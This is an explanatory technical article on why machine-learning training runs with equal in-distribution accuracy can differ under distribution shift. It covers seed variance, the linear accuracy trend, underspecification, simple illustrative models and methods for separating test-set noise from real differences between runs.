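# Why training runs with equal in-distribution accuracy differ under distribution shift

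## Training runs, distribution shift and the linear trend

A neural network is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them to fit a set of examples. Parts of training depend on chance, and a random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, determines how those parts turn out. Two people who use the same data, architecture and settings but different seeds therefore end up with different networks. The two networks usually score almost alike on fresh data that resembles the training data, but they may score differently on other data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained one language model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, but from 0% to 66.2% on pairs in which the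 subject and object had changed places.

A training pipeline is the data, architecture, optimiser and all other settings except the seed. A run is one execution of a pipeline with one seed, and it yields one trained model.

### What the seed changes

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists the sources of randomness in training. The weights start at random values, typically drawn from a bell curve around zero. Training then adjusts them after each small batch of examples, and a random shuffle determines the batches and their order. Many pipelines also apply data augmentation, which alters each image at random (for example, by flipping it or shifting it slightly), and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Some graphics-processor software also gives slightly different results each time it runs, even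 when the random seed is fixed. The only remedy is to switch that behaviour off, which reduced speed by about 15% in the library that Summers and Dinneen tested.

In long training runs, varying one source of randomness can produce about as much variation between runs as varying several. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation. After one pass through the data, varying a single source produced 25 to 40% less variance in test accuracy than varying all three. After 64 passes, this reduction had disappeared. Across 4,000 runs, the standard deviation was 0.158 percentage points when only the initial weights varied and 0.160 when all three sources varied. Jordan then kept the seed fixed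 and multiplied a single initial weight by 1.001. After 128 passes, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of the final loss for models with 300 million parameters. It was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Each figure comes from five models, so the ranking means little, but varying either one alone clearly produces most of the spread. Long training amplifies any small difference, whatever its source. A seed is therefore best thought of as a draw from the set of models the pipeline can produce, rather than as inherently good or bad.

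Many models are trained in two stages, both of which involve randomness. Pretraining fits a network to a large, general dataset, for instance by having it fill in missing words in unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then continues from the resulting weights on labelled examples of one task, sometimes only a few hundred, usually with a small new output layer whose weights start at random. All 100 of McCoy's runs began from the same pretrained copy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The runs differed only in the output layer's initial weights and the order of the examples, so all the variation between them arose in fine-tuning.

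### In-distribution and shifted accuracy

Write D for the distribution that supplied the training examples and D′ for some other distribution. The accuracy of a model f on D is the probability that it labels a random example correctly:

acc_D(f) = Pr[f(x) = y], with (x, y) drawn from D.

In-distribution accuracy is a model's accuracy on held-out examples, which come from the training distribution D but were not used in training. Shifted accuracy is its accuracy on examples from the shifted distribution D′. Many papers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The change from D to D′ can be small, as when researchers rebuild a test set using the original procedure, or large, as when a wildlife classifier is tested on photographs from camera locations that were not in the training set.

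Classical theory connects in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift only loosely. Its guarantees have the form |acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′), where d measures the distance between the original distribution D and the shifted distribution D′. If that distance is large, the bound allows two runs with equal in-distribution accuracy to have very different accuracy under shift.

### The linear trend

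Experimental results have often been far more orderly than the bound requires. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, with different architectures, settings, amounts of data and seeds. They plotted each model's accuracy under shift against its in-distribution accuracy. On many shifts the points lay close to a straight line, well below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal.

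The line is straight only on a stretched scale. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so a gain of one point near the top is a bigger achievement than a gain of one point in the middle. Miller and colleagues therefore applied the probit transform Φ⁻¹ to both axes, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. It sends 50% to 0, 90% to 1.28, 95% to 1.64 and 99% to 2.33, which makes the step from 95% to 99% nearly twice as long as the step from 90% to 95%. (The logit transform does much the same job.) The trend then reads

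Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(acc_D) + b.

For example, with a slope a of 0.7 and an intercept b of zero, a model with 95% in-distribution accuracy would reach about 87.5% on the shifted data, and a model with 90% about 81.5%.

How closely the points keep to the line is what R², the coefficient of determination, measures. Add up the squared vertical distances of the points from the line, divide by the sum of their squared distances from the average, and subtract the result from one. A value of 1 puts every point on the line; at 0 the line predicts no better than the average does. Some of the values that Miller and colleagues report:

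| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | ImageNet-V2, a rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | later years, worst-scoring region | 0.984 | 162 |
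| Wildlife cameras | new locations, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras | new locations, models without pretraining | 0.536 | 63 |

More data or longer training moved models along the line without shifting it. Pretraining had a less consistent effect across datasets. Pretrained models that were then fine-tuned stayed on the common line for CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images but formed a different line for the wildlife camera images.

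R² can be as high for a falling line as for a rising one, and a few outlying points can inflate it. For these reasons, *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict shifted accuracy, prefers Spearman's rank correlation, which measures whether two quantities put the models in the same order. R² can also be misleading for repeated runs, because it compares the scatter around the line with the total variation among the models, and Miller's models vary enormously. Suppose their shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale and R² is 0.99. The scatter around the line then has a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 1.4 percentage points near 80% accuracy. That is small compared with the differences among models that range from poor to excellent, but it may be nearly all the variation among runs of one pipeline, whose in-distribution accuracies differ by a few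 tenths of a point.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how the line could arise. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, with means μ and −μ and spread σ, and a linear classifier with weight vector θ separates them. The shift multiplies μ by α, multiplies the spread by γ, and adds to the mean a step of length β in a random direction Δ. A line of algebra gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D) + (β/γσ) · cos(θ, Δ).

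In high dimensions a random direction is almost orthogonal to any θ chosen without knowledge of it, so the last term shrinks like 1/√d and a line of slope α/γ remains. Two runs with equal in-distribution accuracy can differ under the shift only through that last term, which depends on how far each run's weights happen to point along the shift. The argument fails if the shift is chosen with knowledge of the classifier, or if it changes the shape of the clouds. Results on CIFAR-10 give some support for the second condition. The linear fit had an R² of only 0.44 under plain Gaussian noise, compared with 0.93 under noise with the same covariance as the images.

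Where the linear trend holds, the model with the best in-distribution accuracy is also the best on the shifted data, so people can choose it without collecting labels from the new population. Miller and colleagues go further and conjecture that, for shifts such as the one from CIFAR-10 to its rebuilt test set, one fixed curve predicts the shifted accuracy of every conventionally trained model to within one percentage point. If so, two runs with equal in-distribution accuracy could differ by at most two points on the shifted data.

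The same paper reports exceptions. In the most extreme, a tumour-detection task, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at an unseen hospital. Later work has narrowed the claim further. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to turn the correlation negative. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) finds that most of the leading shifted datasets still show the trend, and attributes this to shifts that leave out the harmful changes in shortcuts the benchmarks are supposed to test. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies subsets, sometimes more than half of a benchmark's shifted examples,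 on which higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. Because the method searches for such subsets, the result is evidence that a pooled figure can hide a reversal, but weaker evidence of how often a new population would show one.

### Underspecification and structural failure

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, sort the possible scatter plots of shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy by shape. In one, the points form a vertical line because models with the same in-distribution accuracy have widely different shifted accuracies. In another, they form a falling line because the models that do best in-distribution do worst after the shift.

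The vertical line is a sign of underspecification, which *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) defines as a property of whole pipelines. Let F be the set of functions from which the pipeline picks a model, and let the risk of f be its expected loss on the training distribution, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. The pipeline searches for a function with low risk and tests it on held-out data. Let F* be the set of functions in F that the pipeline could return with risk close to the minimum. The pipeline is underspecified if F* has many members. By construction, these functions perform about equally well in-distribution, so underspecification is a problem only when they perform differently on D′. F* may well contain a model that performs well on D′, but neither the training objective nor the held-out test favours it, so which member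 the pipeline returns depends on arbitrary choices such as the seed.

Structural failure is the older explanation for poor results under shift. It occurs when the best in-distribution model has to use a cue in the training data that does not carry over to the shifted data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, and they may have used information that the photograph lacks. A model that ignored the ink would score worse on held-out images from the same clinics. Training with more random seeds would not help, since every well-trained run would learn to use the ink.

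One test is to retrain the pipeline with new seeds and see whether the runs fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues first confirm that the runs score almost equally in-distribution, then compare them on data that probe a particular weakness. They measure how much the runs' scores on these data vary and check whether small differences in in-distribution accuracy predict that variation. If they do, the runs were not equally good to begin with. They also check that the differences are systematic and not an accident of which examples the test contains.

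The test is more conclusive when runs differ than when they fail alike. If runs differ by more than chance in the test set can explain, the pipeline is underspecified. If they all fail alike, the failure may be structural, or the optimiser may reach the same shortcut from every seed even though F* contains a better predictor. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat the spread across seeds as a conservative indicator of underspecification. Structural failure and underspecification can also occur together, in which case accuracy drops in every run but by widely varying amounts.

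### Three readings of a gap between two runs

Suppose two training runs of the same pipeline produce models with equal in-distribution accuracy, but on 300 images from a new hospital, one model labels 240 correctly and the other 231. This gap of three percentage points has three possible explanations.

The difference in accuracy between runs may be test-set noise. The runs err on somewhat different borderline images, and another 300 images from the same hospital might reverse their ranking. Jordan derives a formula that estimates how much of the variation between runs would remain on an unlimited test set. If little would remain, choosing the run with the highest score would gain little.

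The gap may also reflect a real difference between the runs on this one shifted population. If so, the first run would beat the second on any large sample from this hospital, and testing both on labelled images from the hospital could show which is better to use there.

A run that does better on one shifted population may also do better on others, because it relies on features that carry over widely. Only then would choosing the better run at one hospital help at the next. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, looked for this kind of persistence in two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2. They fine-tuned each model on at most 128 sentence pairs and measured its accuracy at successive points in training, on the in-distribution test and on seven shifted ones. They subtracted from each shifted accuracy the value predicted from the in-distribution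 accuracy, then correlated the remainders between shifted tests. The correlation was positive for some pairs of tests and negative for others, and the sign for the same pair could change from one model to another. Because they compared stages of training, with three runs per setting, their results are only indirect evidence about finished runs with different seeds. Jordan compared 1,000 finished runs from one ImageNet pipeline and found that an advantage on one shifted set hardly ever carried over to another. The clearest exception was a pair of sets that both contain many sketches.

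## Simple models in which equal accuracy leaves shifted accuracy undetermined

Two training runs can have equal in-distribution accuracy but different accuracy under shift even when the model is a linear classifier with two features, so the effect does not require a deep network.

### Two features

The following example is an illustration, not a model of any real dataset. Two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common. Each of two features follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on +μ in the positive class and on −μ in the negative class, with μ = √2. The classifier multiplies the first feature by cos θ and the second by sin θ, adds the results and predicts the sign of the sum. At θ = 0° it uses only the first feature, at 90° only the second, and at 45° both equally. Its in-distribution accuracy is

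acc_D = Φ(μ cos θ + μ sin θ) = Φ(2 cos(θ − 45°)).

The best angle is 45°, which gives 97.7% accuracy. Runs that end at 30° and 60° both score 97.3%. These two accuracies are exactly equal, so neither run would rank above the other even on an unlimited in-distribution test set.

Suppose that the second feature changes sign in a new population, so that high values now go with the negative class. Accuracy becomes

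acc_D′ = Φ(μ cos θ − μ sin θ) = Φ(2 sin(45° − θ)),

which is 69.8% at 30° and 30.2% at 60°. A sign reversal is a drastic shift, but a milder one also separates the runs. If the second feature merely stops carrying information, because its mean becomes zero in both classes, the run at 30° scores 89.0% and the run at 60° scores 76.0%.

| Angle θ | In-distribution accuracy | Second feature uninformative | Second feature reversed |
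|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 30° | 97.3% | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| 40° | 97.7% | 86.1% | 56.9% |
| 45° | 97.7% | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| 50° | 97.7% | 81.8% | 43.1% |
| 60° | 97.3% | 76.0% | 30.2% |

The cosine in the first formula is flat at its peak, and the sine in the second is steepest where it crosses zero. Moving one degree from the best angle therefore lowers in-distribution accuracy by less than 0.002 percentage points but changes accuracy after the reversal by 1.4 points.

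The same is true of any smooth measure of error. At an optimum inside the range of possible weights, the slope of the in-distribution error is zero in every direction, so a small step t raises that error by only about ½ht², where h is the curvature in the direction of the step. The error on shifted data usually has its minimum elsewhere, so the same step changes it by about gt, where g is its slope in that direction. If a run's in-distribution error is within ε of the minimum, its error on shifted data can therefore differ from the optimum's by up to about g√(2ε/h). Cutting ε to a quarter only halves this difference. For a given g, the difference is largest in directions where the in-distribution error is nearly flat.

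The example also contains structural failure. The best in-distribution classifier scores 50% after the reversal. Only a classifier that ignores the second feature keeps its accuracy, and its in-distribution accuracy is 5.6 points below the best. Between 0° and 45°, in-distribution accuracy rises while shifted accuracy falls, which produces the falling line that Teney and colleagues call misspecification. The runs at 30° and 60° form the vertical line of underspecification. The same pipeline and shift can therefore produce either plot, depending on the angles at which the runs end.

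### An epidemic, a wide network and a genetic risk score

D'Amour and colleagues analyse three simple models in which some directions are almost completely flat, so that training hardly constrains them at all.

One is a standard epidemic model, which divides a population of N people into susceptible, infected and recovered. Let c be the number of people whom one infected person infects per day while everyone is still susceptible, and L the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. The number of infected people, I, then changes at the rate

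dI/dt = c · (S/N) · I − I/L,

where S is the number still susceptible. Early in an epidemic S is close to N, so infections grow exponentially at the rate c − 1/L. Early case counts reveal this rate but very little about c and L separately. A growth rate of 0.1 per day, for instance, fits c = 0.2 with L = 10 and also c = 0.6 with L = 2. In the first case the epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once, in the second with about 1.5%.

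D'Amour and colleagues generated an epidemic from these equations, fitted c and L to its early part by gradient descent, and forecast the rest. Different pairs fitted the early counts equally well but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The starting value of L determined which pair gradient descent returned. The true pair is among those that fit, so this is not a structural failure. Epidemiologists address the problem with outside evidence, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

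The second model is a neural network with one hidden layer and random, fixed first-layer weights W. Training sets only the output weights a, and the prediction is f(x) = a · s(Wx), where s is a fixed nonlinear function. Different seeds give different draws of W. The correct answer is a linear function b · x of d inputs. If the network has more neurons than training examples, many different output weights fit every example exactly. Training gives the solution with the smallest norm, which is also the one gradient descent reaches when the output weights start at zero.

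As the numbers of inputs, neurons and examples grow in fixed proportion, the in-distribution error approaches a value that does not depend on W, so practically every seed gives the same error. Predictions still differ between seeds. Over a wide range of network sizes, the mean squared difference between two runs' predictions is close to twice the mean squared error of either run, as it would be if their errors were uncorrelated. But with far fewer neurons than examples, the two runs' predictions nearly agree.

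D'Amour and colleagues then shift the data by adding one fixed vector to every input. Each trained network responds partly along b, as it should, and partly along a stray direction that depends on its seed. The added vector points along one chosen run's stray direction, at right angles to b so that it doesn't harm every run. It is short compared with the inputs, yet it roughly triples the chosen run's error and barely affects a run with an independent seed.

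This result shows that harmful shifts exist, but not that they are common. For almost every run there is a small shift that harms it but not the others, but D'Amour and colleagues needed to know the run's weights to construct one. In their formula, the extra error is the square of the inner product between the added vector and the run's error in its linear response. A vector in a random direction therefore adds, on average, 1/d as much error as the most harmful vector of the same length, where d is the number of inputs. Their simulations had 80 inputs, so the reduction was to one eightieth.

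The third model uses real data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from a weighted sum of genetic variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so many variants carry almost the same information, and researchers usually sort them into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues used data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict the fluid pressure inside the eye, which matters for glaucoma. They found 4,054 variants associated with this pressure, in 129 clusters, and built 1,000 scores. One score used the variants that a standard tool selects, and each of the other 999 used one randomly chosen variant per cluster. They fitted every score on 82,309 people whom they classed as British by genetic similarity, then tested it on 9,662 more people from that group and on 14,898 people outside it.

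The scores did about equally well on the British test set but varied far more on the non-British one. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so for non-British people, picking the score that did best on British data would have been little better than picking one at random. The standard tool's selection of variants did slightly better than the random selections on the British test set, but not on the non-British one. A likely explanation is that a variant can predict well merely because people inherit it along with the variant that affects eye pressure, and how often they do so differs between populations. The wider spread is unlikely to be due to a small sample, since the non-British test set was the larger of the two. The arbitrary choice here is which variants to include, not a random seed, because a regularised linear regression on a given set of variants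 has only one solution.

### Random shifts in high dimensions

Miller and colleagues prove a result that points the other way, using their Gaussian model of the linear trend, in which a shift in d dimensions scales the class means by α and the spread σ by γ and adds a step of length β in a random direction Δ. For a linear classifier whose weight vector w was chosen without knowledge of Δ, their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

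|Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(w)) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D(w))| ≤ (β/γσ) · √(2 log(2/δ) / d).

The left side is the classifier's vertical distance from a line of slope α/γ on the probit scale. On the right, β/γσ is the length of the random step divided by the spread of the clouds after the shift. The inequality fails with probability at most δ over random draws of the shift, not of the seed.

The proof uses the model's exact formula for shifted accuracy, which implies that the left side equals β/γσ times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and Δ. For a random direction, the probability that this absolute cosine exceeds z is at most 2e^(−dz²/2), and setting this equal to δ gives the bound. Quadrupling the dimension therefore halves the bound on the deviation.

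Miller and colleagues simulate the model with d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ of about 0.032. At these values the typical deviation from the line is 0.05 on the probit scale, or about 1.4 percentage points near 80% accuracy, and the bound at δ = 0.05 is 0.14. With 1,000 dimensions, the typical deviation and the bound would both be ten times as large. Replacing log(2/δ) with log(2K/δ) makes the bound hold for K classifiers at once, and for 1,000 runs this raises it only from 0.14 to 0.23. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests followed the same line in the simulation.

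The theorem is consistent with the two-feature example. Take two runs with equal in-distribution accuracy and with weight vectors w₁ and w₂ of length one. Subtracting the exact expression for one from that for the other gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(w₁)) − Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(w₂)) = (β/γσ) · (w₁ − w₂) · Δ.

The gap depends on how closely the shift aligns with the difference between the runs. In the two-feature example, α, γ and σ are all 1, the reversal moves the class mean by β = 2√2, and Δ points along the second axis. The runs at 30° and 60° differ by 0.37 on that axis, so the gap is 2√2 × 0.37, or about 1.04 on the probit scale, which is the distance between accuracies of 30.2% and 69.8%. If we add 9,998 irrelevant features that both runs ignore, and a shift of the same length points in a random direction in the 10,000-dimensional feature space, the typical gap falls to about 0.015, or a tenth of a percentage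 point of accuracy.

However, high dimension protects less than the formula may suggest. The theorem keeps β fixed as d grows, but a new scanner might change every coordinate by a similar amount. The length of such a shift is proportional to √d, so the bound does not shrink. The number of directions in which the shift can vary also matters. If all the differences between hospitals lie in ten directions on which the classifiers rely heavily, d is effectively ten, however many pixels the images have.

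Miller and colleagues also examine what happens when the assumptions fail. In one simulation, they pointed Δ directly against a particular classifier's weights and made it only 3% as long as the random Δs. By the formula above, this lowers the classifier's probit accuracy by 0.47, which would reduce an accuracy of 80% to about 64%. In another simulation, they added training samples from a distribution related to the shifted one, as pretraining might. The weights then carried some information about Δ, and shifted accuracy improved while in-distribution accuracy fell.

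A shift that isn't chosen to hurt a particular classifier can still break the trend if the features have unequal noise. Suppose that one classifier relies on a faint but clean feature, with mean 0.2 and variance 1/200, and another on a strong but noisy feature, with mean 2 and variance 1/2. Both have an in-distribution accuracy of 99.8%. If a new sensor adds noise of variance 1/8 to every feature, the first classifier's accuracy drops to 71% and the second's only to 99.4%. The added noise is the same for both features but far larger relative to the clean one. In Miller and colleagues' simulation of this case, the linear models that did well under shift were those strongly regularised to keep their squared weights small, which discourages reliance on faint features.

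### When the shift and the differences between runs line up

Jordan leaves open why variation between runs appears alongside distribution shift. In these models it appears because in-distribution error is flat in some directions and the shift is aligned with them. It is harder to establish whether real shifts are aligned in this way. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) argues against treating real shifts as worst cases, because they are not chosen to defeat a particular classifier. If the true labels were as unfavourable as possible, test accuracy would be exactly 0%. But a shift can be far from the worst case without being random, so real shifts may still be aligned with the flat directions.

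Sanyal and colleagues identify one way in which alignment could arise without an adversary. They consider a linear classifier that gives weight to k nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label, and a shift that changes only those features. Let the sizes of the nuisance weights lie between w_min and w_max. Let A measure how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights, let m be the largest score the classifier gives to any example it labels positive, and let s be the random spread of the shift in each feature. If m is at most k · w_min · A, the probability that the shift flips any given positive prediction is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

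Γ = k · (w_min · A − m/k)² / (2 s² w_max²).

Each nuisance feature may contribute very little, but the sum of aligned contributions grows in proportion to k, whereas random contributions largely cancel and their sum grows only as √k. For example, if all nuisance weights are 0.1, A and s are 0.5, and m is 2, the probability of an error is at least 63% with 50 nuisance features and almost 100% with 100.

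On this account, classifiers acquire such weights by memorising wrong labels. The relevant features cannot explain a wrong label, so a model that fits every training example has to use irrelevant ones, which lowers its in-distribution accuracy only slightly. Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning more than 400 models on satellite images in which region correlated with label. When they corrupted labels with a probability of one half and trained to a perfect fit, models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. With clean labels, or when the models did not fit the noisy labels completely, the two accuracies were positively correlated.

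This work explains how a classifier can fail badly, but it doesn't directly explain why two runs would differ. If every run memorises the same wrong labels through the same features, they will all fail in the same way. Shifted accuracy varies between runs only if different seeds lead to different nuisance weights, as in D'Amour and colleagues' random network.

The kind of shift also matters. In their work on misspecified benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features, and show that the linear trend disappears when those conditions hold. They recommend looking for these shifts in natural interventions, such as a pandemic. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) distinguishes changes in the inputs from concept shift, a change in how the label depends on the input. Its explanation of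 the linear trend in error fails under concept shift, and there was no clear trend in its experiments on tumour images from a new hospital or on artificially fogged photographs. Disagreement, the rate at which two models give different answers, still followed a line on both, because it does not depend on the labels. Disagreement can therefore be predictable where accuracy is not, but measuring it does not show which run is right.

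*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) proposes a measure of how underspecified a dataset leaves the choice of model. The measure is the share of all possible models, by volume, that belongs to the largest group whose members have low training and validation error but almost always disagree with one another on shifted data. Taken literally, this definition is too strict for the two-class problems the paper considers, because three models cannot all give different answers when there are only two classes. A usable version would require disagreement on a sizeable share of examples. The paper's main conclusion is that, without further assumptions, in-distribution validation accuracy is not a reliable basis for choosing a model for shifted data, and this does not depend on how much disagreement the definition requires.

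Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, assume that some relationship between features and labels stays the same across the two distributions. They work out, for large samples, when the original data suffice, when unlabelled data from the new population are enough, and when labels from it are necessary. In the two-feature example, unlabelled data from the new population would show that the two clouds now lie along the other diagonal, but not which one is positive. A few labelled examples would identify the positive cloud, as would knowing that the first feature has kept its meaning.

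## Separating test-set noise from real differences between runs

In the two-feature example, the formulas give each run's exact accuracy over an unlimited population. Real runs are scored on a finite test set, so part of the spread between their scores is test-set noise. Jordan shows how to measure that part.

### Single examples and pairs of examples

Let h be the network that one run produces, and let eᵢ(h) be 1 if h labels test example i wrongly and 0 if it labels it correctly. The test-set error on a set S of n examples is the average

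err_S(h) = (1/n) · Σᵢ eᵢ(h).

The distribution-wise error err(h) is 1 − acc_D(h), or 1 − acc_D′(h) if S comes from a shifted distribution. Error and accuracy have the same variance, so the results below hold for both.

Now suppose that many runs of one pipeline face the same test set, and let εᵢ be the share of runs that mislabel example i. An example that every run gets right adds nothing to the differences between runs, and neither does one that every run gets wrong. Examples near the borderline, which some runs get right and others wrong, produce all the variation. The variance of eᵢ across runs is εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), as for a biased coin. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all pairs, so

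Var(err_S) = (1/n²) · Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) + (1/n²) · Σ_{i≠j} Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ).

The covariance of two examples is the share of runs that get both wrong minus εᵢεⱼ, the share expected if the two errors were independent. It is positive when runs that miss one example are more likely to miss the other. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020) had already used this decomposition to explain unstable scores on language tests.

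The covariances can matter far more than the single-example terms. Suppose there are 100 examples, and half the runs get each one wrong. If the errors are independent, the runs' scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If all 100 examples depend on the same feature, so that each run gets them all right or all wrong, the standard deviation is 50 points. Each example has the same 50% error rate in both cases, so looking at examples one at a time can't distinguish them.

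The two parts of the sum also behave differently as the test set grows. There are n single-example terms but n(n − 1) ordered pairs. After division by n², the single-example part shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the other part approaches the average covariance. On an unlimited test set, only the average covariance is left. Jordan's first lemma states this exactly: for two examples drawn independently from the distribution,

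Var(err(h)) = E[Cov(e₁, e₂)].

The distribution-wise variance, which is the variance across runs of true accuracy (accuracy on unlimited data), equals the average covariance between errors on pairs of examples. This is because one run can have higher true accuracy than another only if it makes fewer errors on many examples at once.

### An unbiased estimate

Averaged over random test sets of n independent examples, the variance of the runs' scores is

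E[Var(err_S)] = (1 − 1/n) · Var(err(h)) + (1/n) · E[ε(1 − ε)].

The last term is test-set noise. It is there even if all runs have exactly the same true accuracy, which is why the raw variance of test scores overstates the real differences between runs. Jordan's Theorem 2 removes it:

σ̂² = n/(n − 1) · [Var(err_S) − (1/n²) · Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)].

The term after the minus sign is the variance that the scores would have if errors on different examples were independent. Averaged over random test sets, σ̂² equals the distribution-wise variance. σ̂² is also the average covariance over all pairs of distinct test examples. The version in Jordan's appendix counts each pair twice, which would double the estimate. The formula above is quicker to compute than the average over pairs, since 10,000 examples have 10,000 variances but about 50 million covariances.

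Jordan applied it to CIFAR-10 networks, with 60,000 runs for each length of training and a test set of 10,000 images. All figures in the table are standard deviations across runs, in percentage points.

| Passes through the data | Observed test accuracy | Expected if errors were independent | Estimated true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.033 |

The subtraction uses variances, not standard deviations. After 64 passes, 0.149² − 0.145² is about 0.0012, which gives a standard deviation of a little over 0.03. After 4 passes, 0.56² − 0.22² is about 0.265, which gives a standard deviation of 0.52. Real differences between runs therefore make up about 85% of the variance after 4 passes but only 5% after 64.

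The best and worst of the 60,000 long runs differed by 1.4 points on the test set. If the runs' true accuracies follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.033 points, the highest and lowest true accuracies would differ by only about 0.3 points.

Jordan also looked at pairs of images. In one pair, 36.2% of the long runs labelled the first image correctly and 60.7% the second. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Only five pairs in the whole test set departed from independence by more than two percentage points. This is a weak test, because a covariance of 0.02, or two percentage points, in every pair would give true accuracy a standard deviation of 14 points. The estimated standard deviation of 0.033 points corresponds to an average covariance of about one ten-millionth, which is far too small to see in any single pair.

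Measuring a quantity this small takes many runs. If scores are normally distributed, a variance estimated from R runs has a relative standard error of about √(2/(R − 1)), which is 0.6% for 60,000 runs but 14% for 100. With 100 runs, an excess of 5% over the variance expected from independent errors would be too small to detect, and the estimated excess could easily be negative. Far fewer runs are needed to measure a large excess, like that after 4 passes through the training data or on the shifted ImageNet sets that Jordan also tested.

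The divisor also matters when there are few runs. Suppose you have ten runs and divide by nine to get the variance of the scores, but compute the noise term from the plain shares εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), which amounts to dividing by ten. The noise term is then 10% too small. For the long CIFAR-10 runs, this error alone would add more apparent variance than the real differences between them do.

### The split-half check

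As a check that needs no formula, Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves of 5,000 images, ranked the runs on one half and looked at their scores on the other. A run that is truly more accurate should keep its lead on the second half, while a run that leads only because it happened to get the borderline images in the first half right should lose it.

After 4 passes through the training data, runs that did well on one half of the test set also tended to do well on the other. After 64 passes, the run with the highest score on the first half did no better than average on the second. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average there by about 0.26 points, judging from the spread of scores, but by only 0.02 points on the second half. Training many runs this way and keeping the top scorer would therefore improve accuracy on new images very little.

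The check and the estimator both measure the distribution-wise variance. The covariance between the two half-scores is the average covariance between pairs of examples, one from each half, so its expected value is that variance. Jordan's estimates imply a correlation between halves of about 0.7 after 4 passes through the training data and below 0.1 after 64.

The same approach can show when choosing among runs is worthwhile. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller model, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21. The top 15% of runs on the validation data were just 0.09 points better than average on the test data, so keeping the best run would mostly select for luck on the validation set. For the larger model, the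 two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation came from real differences between runs. Earlier researchers had reported large gains from fine-tuning the larger model many times and keeping the best run, and this result supports the practice.

### Why runs of equal quality score differently

Jordan traces test-set noise to class-wise calibration, which *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) found to hold approximately in trained networks. If a training pipeline is calibrated in this sense, then of all the images that between 30% and 40% of runs label "cat", between 30% and 40% are cats.

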